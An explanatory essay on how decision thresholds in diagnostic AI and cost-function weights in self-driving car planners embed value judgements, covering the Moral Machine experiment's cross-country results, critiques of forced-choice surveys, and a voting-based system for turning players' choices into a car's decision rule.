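# Value trade-offs in self-driving cars and diagnostic AI: how they differ between countries and who sets them

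## How a decision rule contains a value judgement

Self-driving cars and diagnostic programs act, or advise people to act, before anyone knows the outcome. A self-driving car has to get past a cyclist who may swerve. A diagnostic program reads an X-ray, a photograph of the retina or blood results and recommends further tests for some patients. A car that drives too aggressively may hit someone, and one that drives too cautiously may block the road. Similarly, a diagnostic program can miss a cancer or send a healthy person for a biopsy. Unless the system improves, making one of these mistakes rarer usually makes the other more common. This is a value trade-off, a choice in which getting more of one thing people care about means accepting less of another. Engineers, doctors, regulators and health services in different countries do not all make that choice in the same way.

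A self-driving car or diagnostic AI first estimates something, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds or how likely a patient is to have cancer. A decision rule then turns the estimate into an action, such as braking or referring the patient. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, holds that information should be neutral about preferences but that decisions cannot be. Anyone with enough records can check an estimate. If a program gives a hundred patients a 10% chance of cancer, about ten of them should turn out to have it. But no record shows whether 10% is enough to justify a biopsy. Hospital data can show how often biopsies cause infections and how much longer people live when doctors find a cancer early, but not how many infections one early diagnosis is worth. Somebody has to decide that before the program can recommend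 anything.

### The threshold in medicine

The standard treatment of this problem goes back to a 1975 article by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, and the argument is short. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. If the disease is there, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If it is not there, acting does a harm H. The expected benefit of acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so acting is worthwhile when

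p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the score above which a diagnostic program raises an alarm (here the score is the probability). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), so only the ratio of B to H matters. Since B is what a sick patient loses if nobody acts, the ratio also measures how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If a missed case is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and if it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, derive the threshold from the number of biopsies a urologist would do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A urologist who would do at most ten has a threshold of 10%, whether or not the urologist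 has ever put it that way.

Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a cancer. A program sorts them into four groups, and its estimates are accurate:

| Patients | Estimated probability | Cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 5 |
| 250 | 8% | 20 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 50 | 70% | 35 |

Each of the three thresholds gives a quite different service. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

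| Threshold | Alarms | Cancers found | False alarms | Cancers missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 405 | 5 | 95% | 55% |
| 10% | 250 | 75 | 175 | 25 | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 65 | 35% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% finds 20 more cancers but causes 230 more false alarms, or 11.5 for each extra cancer found. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm will prefer the lower threshold, and someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad will prefer the higher one. They can agree on every number in both tables and disagree only about the 250 patients in the 8% group. A better program that split this group into people who are clearly ill and people who are clearly well would end the disagreement, even if neither person's values changed. Better estimates make the value judgement matter for fewer patients,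 but it still matters as long as some patients fall between those two groups.

Using a statistic to choose the threshold still involves a value judgement. One popular method picks the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and that it amounts to setting the threshold at the disease rate. In the imagined group, that rate is 10%. In a town where only 2% of patients had the disease, the method would set the threshold at 2% and so treat a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody there had made that judgement. Leaving the threshold at 50% also involves a value judgement, because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary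 biopsy as equally bad. A hospital still needs a threshold because, as Vickers and colleagues point out, a predicted risk of 40% is useless for a decision if no one knows whether 40% is high or low.

Evidence does bear on B and H. Whether early treatment helps at all is a factual matter, and sometimes it doesn't. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in ovarian and reproductive health, cites a trial in which doctors started chemotherapy earlier because a blood marker for ovarian cancer had risen, and the patients did not live longer as a result. If acting on an alarm brings no benefit, the alarm isn't justified, however much people fear cancer.

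Informed people can disagree widely about where to set a decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, and so whether the patient needs advanced or more conservative surgery. The usual recommendation is a threshold of 10%. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, that threshold caught 414 of the cancers, missed 20 and marked 164 women with benign tumours for advanced surgery. But when the researchers consulted clinicians from different countries, the thresholds considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary advanced operations, and at 40% as much as one and a half.

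In the same test, the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's estimates implied, so a surgeon who thought the threshold was 10% was really waiting for a somewhat higher risk. An error in estimating the risk can therefore look just like a deliberate choice of threshold.

Changing the threshold does not always involve a trade-off. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compares a model for prostate cancer with a fixed rule for deciding on biopsies. At a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no more significant cancers than the rule did. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers, which is one for every three and a half extra biopsies avoided. Whether that is too many depends on the patient. The study suggests the higher threshold for people who especially want to avoid a biopsy or who have other serious illnesses.

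Readers of a study often cannot see where the threshold was set or why. Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, pooled 14 studies of programs that look for age-related macular degeneration, a cause of blindness in older people, and found an average sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 93%. The individual studies ranged from 75% to 99% on sensitivity and from 66% to 100% on specificity, and some did not fully report thresholds fixed in advance. In direct comparisons, the programs had higher specificity but slightly lower sensitivity than human graders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight is given to missed cases and to false alarms. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, is more open about this choice. It gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at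 thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, so that a cardiologist can compare them.

### The weight in a driving program

A car chooses among paths. Its trajectory planner, the software that generates possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one, scores each path with a cost function, and the path with the lowest score wins. A stripped-down cost function needs only two terms:

cost = w × (probability of a collision) + (seconds of delay).

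The weight w is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Overtaking at once means no delay and a collision probability of 3 in a million. Waiting until the road widens takes ten seconds longer and lowers the probability to 1 in a million. If w is 4 million, overtaking counts as 12 seconds of delay and waiting as 4 + 10 = 14, so the car overtakes. If w is 8 million and everything else is the same, overtaking counts as 24 seconds and waiting as 8 + 10 = 18, so the car waits.

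The decision changes at 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The car can behave as though someone had judged a crash to be as bad as 58 days of waiting, even if nobody did. The arithmetic is the same as for the medical threshold. Waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the collision probability by more than 10/w, where the ten seconds correspond to the false alarm and the collision to the missed case.

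Real cost functions have more terms, including comfort, steering and keeping to the lane, and some developers publish the weights. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe a planner built in Karlsruhe that first rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. It then ranks the rest partly by a weighted average in which time to collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. Safety margin therefore has half the weight in that average, and progress just over a third. The team gives engineering reasons for this, saying that time to collision is the most immediate safety signal available and that comfort serves as a tiebreaker. The safety checks also contain judgements. They count only at-fault collisions, and a predicted crash into a stationary obstacle can at worst halve a path's collision score, while one with a moving road user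 can reduce it to zero.

How finely designers divide the terms also matters. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) gives clearance from obstacles and obedience to traffic rules separate weights, which the standard version of its planner does not. A designer can then put more weight on leaving room for a cyclist than on obeying a painted line. Designers also choose whose danger the risk term includes. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) can count the risk to the car, the risk to others, or both.

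In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) say that engineers usually tune these weights by trial before release and then leave them alone. Their system, tested in simulation at Delft, lets the passenger help tune them. When a passenger tells the car "I am feeling dizzy", a language model proposes new weights and explains the change in everyday words. The planner applies the change only if the passenger agrees. The passenger cannot change the very large penalty on any path whose collision probability exceeds 5%. Below that threshold, the passenger can adjust the weight on collision risk like the others.

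### Why countries may need different settings

A threshold or a weight may differ between two countries even when their people care about the same things. The right setting could differ for at least four reasons: values, circumstances, law and institutions.

An example from Vickers and colleagues helps separate values from circumstances. A drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If a stroke and a heart attack are equally bad, the drug is worth taking once a patient's risk of a heart attack passes 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug instead prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though nobody's values had changed. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a separate number for how bad the patient thinks the treatment's harm is relative to the disease. A patient who thinks a stroke is twice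 as bad as a heart attack has a threshold of 20% with the weaker drug. If one clinic uses a threshold of 5% and another uses 20%, only someone who knows which drug each clinic uses can tell how much of the difference comes from values.

Such circumstances are common. Where scans are scarce, each false alarm also delays a patient who is really ill, so H is larger. If H doubles, someone who started from a ratio of 19 to 1 ends up with a threshold of about 9.5% instead of 5%. In rural Burkina Faso, the setting of *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, doctors may have to decide on treatment with few tests. Disease rates matter in a less obvious way, because many programs output a raw score whose meaning depends on how common the disease is. If a score is equally frequent among the sick and the healthy, it indicates a 10% probability of disease where 10% of patients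 have the disease, but only a 1% probability where 1% have it. A hospital that imports the program and wants to keep its old balance between misses and false alarms therefore has to change the score that triggers an alarm. For self-driving cars, lane width and the number of cyclists have similar effects.

Legislators can also forbid a consideration, as German and EU rules forbid a car to weigh features such as age or sex when choosing between human lives, or they can set a standard that every vehicle must meet. A law may well have begun as a value judgement, but a company's compliance with it is little evidence of what its engineers or customers think. Institutions matter too, meaning who has the authority to change a setting, who pays for a false alarm and who takes the blame for a miss. A screening service with a fixed budget has a reason to keep alarms down that a clinic paid for each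 biopsy does not have, even if the doctors in both would say the same things about cancer.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine*, a 2024 review, distinguishes relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's culture, from the more modest observation that the facts of a case affect what is right in it. Two health services can therefore hold the same principle and still be right to act differently. The ADNEX range of 5% to 40% needs careful interpretation because Van Calster and colleagues name patients' preferences and the health system among the things that can change the weights, and the range alone does not show how much each contributed.

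### Whose values, and how the public can have a say

Value alignment means making a system's decisions fit the values of the people it serves or affects. Most of the difficulty is that these people can have conflicting values. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that technical work on alignment mostly deals with one person and one machine, and they argue that systems should also respond to a range of people's views. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and likewise included balancing different groups' conflicting demands in their definition.

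In medicine, the patient is the obvious person to make the value judgement. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that the program should put patients' values first, because patients differ in how they weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed illness. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses "machine paternalism" to describe programmers' values quietly replacing the patient's. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life.

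Paté-Cornell describes a woman whose biopsy was negative but whose scan remained slightly unclear. An AI system recommended surgery to make sure. She declined, and 25 years later she was still free of cancer. Paté-Cornell concludes that the woman decided rightly, though one good outcome cannot establish that. Her decision differed from the recommendation partly because she had information about her health and family that the system lacked, and partly because she made a different judgement about how much risk to accept.

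The patient's claim is strong because the patient suffers most of the harm from either mistake, although a long queue for scans spreads some of it to others. A passenger's claim is weaker because, in the overtaking example, the passenger loses the ten seconds but the cyclist faces the greater danger. A passenger who lowers the weight on collisions is therefore saving time at someone else's risk. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob with which passengers could set their own tolerance for risk, and sees a liability problem if the car crashed while the knob was set to high. The cyclist could also object, having had no say in the setting.

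If the people affected are many and disagree, someone has to collect their views or decide without them. In medical AI it is mostly the developers who set the performance targets, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026). The public has five main ways in:

- Surveys ask a sample of people what they would accept, as *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* does with Swedish doctors and citizens on sensitivity and specificity, and as the Moral Machine experiment did with crash dilemmas.
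- Votes have people choose between particular outcomes, and a formula then combines the choices into a rule.
- In a consultation, a government or company publishes a proposal and invites comments before settling it.
- A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the public, that hears evidence, deliberates and gives a verdict.
- Local choice of settings lets a hospital, a city or a single user adjust the threshold or weight after the system arrives.

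## The Moral Machine experiment

The largest survey about crashes with self-driving cars was the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The game shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. If it stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills another. The player sees pictures of both outcomes and clicks on the one they think is better. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The player cannot make the car stop in time or have it choose at random.

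Nine factors vary from one dilemma to the next. Six concern who the characters are and how many there are: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software sets the other three at random in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six factors and one that is entirely random. With 20 characters and groups of one to five, there are about 26 million possible dilemmas.

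### What the players preferred

Researchers can learn little about a player's reasons from a single answer. Someone who spares a girl crossing legally over an old man crossing illegally may be thinking about age, sex or the law. But the software shuffles the factors, so the young cross illegally about as often as the old, and over millions of dilemmas the other factors average out. The researchers can then subtract the probability that players spare the old from the probability that they spare the young. The difference is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one attribute changes the probability of being spared, averaged over all other attributes.

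For youth the AMCE was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must have been about 0.745 and 0.255. In other words, players spared the young roughly three times out of four. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine values:

| Players tended to spare | over | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| humans | pets | 0.58 |
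| more characters | fewer characters | 0.51 |
| the young | the old | 0.49 |
| people crossing legally | people crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| people of higher status | people of lower status | 0.35 |
| the fit | the unfit | 0.16 |
| women | men | 0.12 |
| pedestrians | passengers | 0.10 |
| those who survive if the car stays on course | those who survive if it swerves | 0.06 |

An AMCE of 0.5 for youth could mean that every player spares the young in three dilemmas out of four. It could also mean that half the players always spare the young while the other half ignore age, and so spare the young half the time. Anyone who wants to turn the answers into a rule needs to know which is true, because in the second case half the players want age left out.

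The AMCE also does not measure how many pensioners players would sacrifice for one child. The AMCEs for sparing the young and for sparing more characters are almost equal, but the second is an average over groups that were larger by one to four characters.

Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any preference or changed one by as much as 0.1. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, though women did so more. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues warned governments that follow Germany to expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

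### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 players and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then standardised the AMCEs, expressing each one as its distance from the average across countries, in units of the typical spread between countries. Otherwise, a factor on which countries differ widely would have dominated the comparison. A clustering program joined the most similar countries into small groups, then merged similar groups into larger ones until they formed a single tree with three main branches.

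The Western branch contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern branch includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. Language does not seem to explain the pattern. Spain is next to Portugal in the Western branch, not with Spanish-speaking Latin America, and the same three groups appeared among players who looked only at the pictures and not at the written descriptions.

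The groups differed most visibly over age. Players in Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than players elsewhere, and those in Southern countries had a much stronger one. The preference for sparing people of high status followed the same pattern. Southern players also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three groups had about the same preference for sparing people who crossed legally, and the same slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

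The scores for single countries are relative. The project's website puts each preference on a scale where the weakest of 117 countries scores 0 and the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for sparing the young as 0.68 in Mexico, 0.63 in the United States, 0.28 in Japan and 0.10 in China. China's 0.10 means that its preference was close to the weakest in the ranking, but Chinese players may still have spared the young often. Japan's 0.00 for sparing the larger group means that its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries, not that Japanese players saw no difference between one death and five.

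Countries therefore differ mostly in how strong their preferences are, which can still change a decision when two preferences conflict. For example, people in two countries may both prefer to save the young and to save more lives, yet disagree about whether a car should hit one child or two pensioners. Clustering produces groups even when countries differ only gradually, so the three groups are best treated as a convenient summary.

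### What the differences go along with

Awad and colleagues compared the preferences with statistics about each country and found several correlations:

- In individualistic cultures, players had a stronger preference for saving more lives. In collectivistic ones, which emphasise respect for older people, they had a weaker preference for the young.
- In richer countries and those with a stronger rule of law, players were harder on people who crossed illegally.
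- Where incomes were more unequal, players treated high- and low-status characters more unequally.
- Where women's health and survival were better relative to men's, players had a stronger preference for sparing women.

Players also tended to answer more like Americans if their country was closer to the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings.

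These correlations are good evidence that the game measured something real, because random clicking would not line up with independent figures on incomes or life expectancy. They are much weaker evidence about causes, which the researchers did not try to establish. Rich countries also tend to be individualistic and to have reliable courts, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. The results held up when the researchers controlled for several other variables, but this accounts only for those variables. The researchers offer two explanations for the correlation with inequality. Living among rich and poor people may lead players to value them differently, or a weak belief in equality may produce both the income gap and the players' answers.

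Patterns across countries don't necessarily hold for individuals within them. Players in richer countries were less tolerant of jaywalkers, but a player's own income made little difference to any of the nine preferences. The correlation also doesn't show whether countries differ in their values or their circumstances. The researchers suggest that people who often see rule-breaking go unpunished become more tolerant of it. In some cities, crossing illegally may also be the only practical way to get across a road. If so, building more crossings might change people's answers without changing their values.

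### The missing option to treat people equally

The players could not say that a car should ignore who people are. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had created some of the preferences. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, chosen to resemble each country's population, and split them at random. One half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men. The other half could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally.

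When participants had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% chose women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Similarly, 96.1% saved children over elderly people when forced to choose, but 77.3% preferred equal treatment when it was an option. Bigman and Gray conclude that forced choices can reveal a bias that people do not want a car to have. They point out that if the game had made players choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial preference, but nobody would take that as evidence that people want racist cars.

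In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), published in the same journal, the game's creators, Awad and colleagues, object to the wording of the options. They argue that the third sounded better because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. They note that the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this problem. Their second survey, of 843 Americans, reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex and 61.1% wanted them to ignore age. In a third survey, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only things like the number of people to one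 that also considered age, sex and status. Because that question grouped the three features together, neither answer suited someone who wanted cars to consider age but not status.

The reply also contains unpublished data from the game. After a session, players could set a slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant that both sides should count equally. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. For sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, the most common setting was the midpoint. Social status was the exception, because players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

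However, each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own earlier choices. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that players may not have wanted to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they counted only players who had moved a given slider, but those players had also started from an estimated position. The sliders are therefore weaker evidence on age, where players mostly kept to their earlier choices, than on status, where they departed from them.

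"Treat equally" is also ambiguous. It could mean tossing a coin, so that everyone has the same chance of surviving, or staying on course whoever is in front of the car. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, propose the term "impartiality" instead. A choice is impartial if certain considerations, here personal characteristics, have no influence on it. Several decision rules meet that condition, so the car still needs a specific one. For example, if a woman is in the car's path and a man is standing to the side, a rule of never swerving kills the woman. She doesn't have an equal chance of surviving, but the choice is impartial because her sex didn't influence it.

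The choice between impartial rules can change how many people die. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, and it can swerve only into one of them. If the rule is never to swerve, both die. If the car chooses at random among all three paths, both may die. If it chooses at random between the two swerves, one dies.

In one study, 102 people answered nine questions, each of which let them save either of two people or follow one of three impartial rules: do nothing, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They chose doing nothing 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. Support varied even more with how the two victims differed. Participants chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time when the victims differed in sex and 73.5% when they differed in status (a doctor or a homeless person), but only 41.2% when they differed in age,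 where the rest wanted to save the child.

If everyone who wants a factor left out ignored it in the game, and everyone else always spared the favoured group, the AMCE would equal the share of people who do not want the factor left out. This gives a rough way to compare these surveys with the game.

| Factor | AMCE in the game | Wanted it ignored, second 2020 survey | AMCE this would produce | Chose an impartial rule, 2025 survey | AMCE this would produce |
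|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% | 0.39 | 41.2% | 0.59 |
| Social status | 0.35 | 84.7% | 0.15 | 73.5% | 0.26 |
| Sex | 0.12 | 92.6% | 0.07 | 89.5% | 0.10 |

These comparisons are inexact because the samples differ and people who want equality may still choose by age when a game forces them to choose. But the game's figure for age lies between the other two, and its figure for sex is only slightly too high. Forced choice seems to have given a misleading result for status, and the slider results support this. Bigman and Gray's criticism of the method is therefore right, but a substantial number of people do want cars to favour children.

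The same problem affects research on language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with 10,000 similar dilemmas and measures how far each model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones. A model that ignored social status would score worse on this measure, even though most players asked for that on the sliders.

### Who played, and whether surveys agree

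The players were not a random sample of the population. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their sample is probably close to the tech-savvy people who will use self-driving cars first. They also reweighted the answers to correct for differences between the players and the population, but this cannot remove every difference between people who play such a game and people who don't. The mix of players may also vary between countries. Where few people are online, the players may be mostly students and engineers, while elsewhere they may be a broader group. Part of a gap between two countries' answers could come from this difference.

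Surveys with better samples support some of the results. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group closely matched the game's worldwide pattern. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) gave a single scenario to a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden. A rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit the rock and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians on a crossing in the other lane. The researchers varied the number of people in each group from one to five.

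When everyone was an adult and nobody was to blame, the Swedes spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices. This fell to 61% if the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89% if they were children. So the Swedes, like the players, cared about age and about obeying the law. But they favoured pedestrians far more than the players did, who spared them about 55% of the time (an AMCE of 0.10). One likely reason is that the car in the Swedish scenario could kill pedestrians only by swerving into them, whereas in the game they were sometimes already in its path.

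The Swedish study also comes closer to the weights a car's software would need. The average respondent wanted the car to spare a single pedestrian unless it was carrying about four passengers. The threshold was about two passengers for a jaywalker and about six for a child. When nobody was to blame, each adult pedestrian after the first counted about as much as one passenger. Only 20% of respondents always chose to save the larger number of people.

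Answers also depend on whose perspective people take. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. The gap narrowed as the number of pedestrians grew but mostly did not close. Moral Machine players saw the scene from outside and answered as observers, so a buyer thinking about a family car may well answer differently.

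### Certainty and rarity

In the game, the characters' deaths are certain and the car identifies them without error. A real car might be able to make only a rough estimate of whether the figure ahead is a child and whether a swerve would kill anyone. Awad and colleagues call their assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. But uncertainty may change what people want. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not that led to the best outcome.

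Critics also argue that such crashes are too rare to matter. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare they are, since drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that society should agree on a rule in advance, even for very rare cases. That is reasonable, but a rule that cars almost never use deserves less of engineers' time than one they use every minute.

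Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair defend the use of far-fetched cases against the related complaint that answers to them are worthless as evidence. They argue, as philosophers have about other thought experiments, that the evidence lies in how the answer changes between two cases that differ in one respect. If people spare a pedestrian who crosses legally but not one who jaywalks, the law matters to them, however odd both cases are. This method works less well for setting numerical weights than for finding out what people care about, because the strength of a preference may differ in ordinary traffic. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) likewise accepts that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics, but argues that using them to settle how a machine should act is a mistake, and a potentially dangerous one.

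Self-driving cars face the same kind of trade-off in ordinary traffic, but there the outcomes are uncertain. A car that moves away from a truck may move closer to a cyclist, which shifts risk from one person to another even if there is no crash. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call this a continuous trolley problem, after the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They later presented such situations to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries, and report in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) that preferences were "strikingly similar" across cultures. In every country, the vast majority did not want the car simply to make accidents as unlikely as possible.

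This is the most important cross-cultural result since the Moral Machine game, because it suggests that countries may disagree much less about everyday risk than about whom to kill in a crash. It does not refute the game's three groups of countries, because it covers only eight countries compared with the game's 130, and people can agree about sharing risk while disagreeing about how much a child's life should count. But a manufacturer that used the game to decide how cautiously its cars should drive in Japan or Mexico would be relying on answers about whom to kill in a crash, not about everyday risk.

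### Whether anyone may make this choice

The philosopher John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), rejects the whole project. As Harris understands it, the researchers want to discover what the public prefers, treat that as moral permission, and then let cars kill people outside to save the people inside. He replies that drivers may not expose innocent road users to death to avoid a risk to themselves. One of his examples is an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors were charged with murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to stay alive. Harris thinks a poll can't make such killing permissible, any more than it can settle whether the earth is flat.

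Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair answer that laws can change, and that public preferences are a normal part of how democracies change them. They also point out that other legal systems treat such cases differently. In German law, a drowning sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them has acted illegally but may be excused from punishment, because it would be too much to demand that people sacrifice themselves. This second reply doesn't help a carmaker much, because an engineer writing software in an office is in no danger. As the authors note, on the conservative reading of German law, only the person whose life is at stake can use this excuse.

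Their better argument is that programming a car differs from driving one. A driver reacts in an instant, whereas a regulator can consider in advance what thousands of cars should do. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) draws on the same difference when it objects to asking individuals what one car should do and then making the answer a rule for every car. Such a rule affects how people walk, drive and build streets, and a player looking at two pictures has no reason to think about those effects.

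Harris's legal argument is strongest when a car would steer into a bystander to protect its passengers. It is weaker when the brakes have failed and both groups are pedestrians, because the car will kill someone whether it swerves or stays on course. Awad and colleagues did not claim that majority support in the poll makes a rule right. They wrote that governments should not treat the data as the final word, and hoped that the game would lead to proper public consultations.

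The game's creators claimed that people will refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' ethics unacceptable. The game could not test this because its players were not buying cars. An earlier study by three of the creators offers some support. According to Habla and colleagues, people in that study approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but did not want to buy one.

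## Turning votes into a decision rule

Awad and colleagues presented the Moral Machine as a study of what people prefer, but three of them also helped design a system that would use players' answers to make a car's decisions, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so a car that needs an answer can use society's opinion as an approximation. They intend the system only for unavoidable crashes that the law does not settle.

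### From millions of answers to one formula

The system has four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** The team used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million players, or about 14 each. It describes every outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, female doctors or dogs are in the group and whether they are crossing legally.
2. **Fit a utility function to each player.** A utility function scores how good the player thinks an outcome is. Here it multiplies each of the 23 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model also adds random noise. If one outcome scores higher than the other by 1, the player chooses it 84% of the time, and if it scores higher by 2, 98% of the time. A program finds the weights that make the player's actual choices most probable.
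3. **Average the weights over all players.** The team does this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. **Choose.** In a crash, the car calculates the average utility of each option and takes the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaging step on 3,000 test dilemmas. The averaged formula picked the same winner as an election among the players' separate models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little of what the models contain, but this test doesn't show how well the models describe the players. In simulations with invented voters, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. The real players made only about 14 choices each, though the researchers expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out across players.

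### What the theorem covers

The team's main theorem connects the arithmetic in step 4 to voting. Voting rules often pick different winners from the same votes. For example, plurality counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives an option points for its place in every voter's ranking.

The theorem depends on a property called swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with the two exchanged. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions. In the team's model, the option with the highest average utility always swap-dominates the rest, so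 the car can choose by comparing average utilities instead of running an election.

They also prove that the choice is stable under the Borda count and one other common rule. If the car would swerve left when it has three options, it will still swerve left when one of the other two is unavailable. Without this property, adding or removing an option the car would not choose could change who dies.

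However, the theorem applies to the rankings that the averaged formula generates, not to the players' own votes. The voting rules agree partly because step 3 has already averaged everyone into a single set of weights, removing the disagreements that would have led the rules to different results.

### Pooling countries

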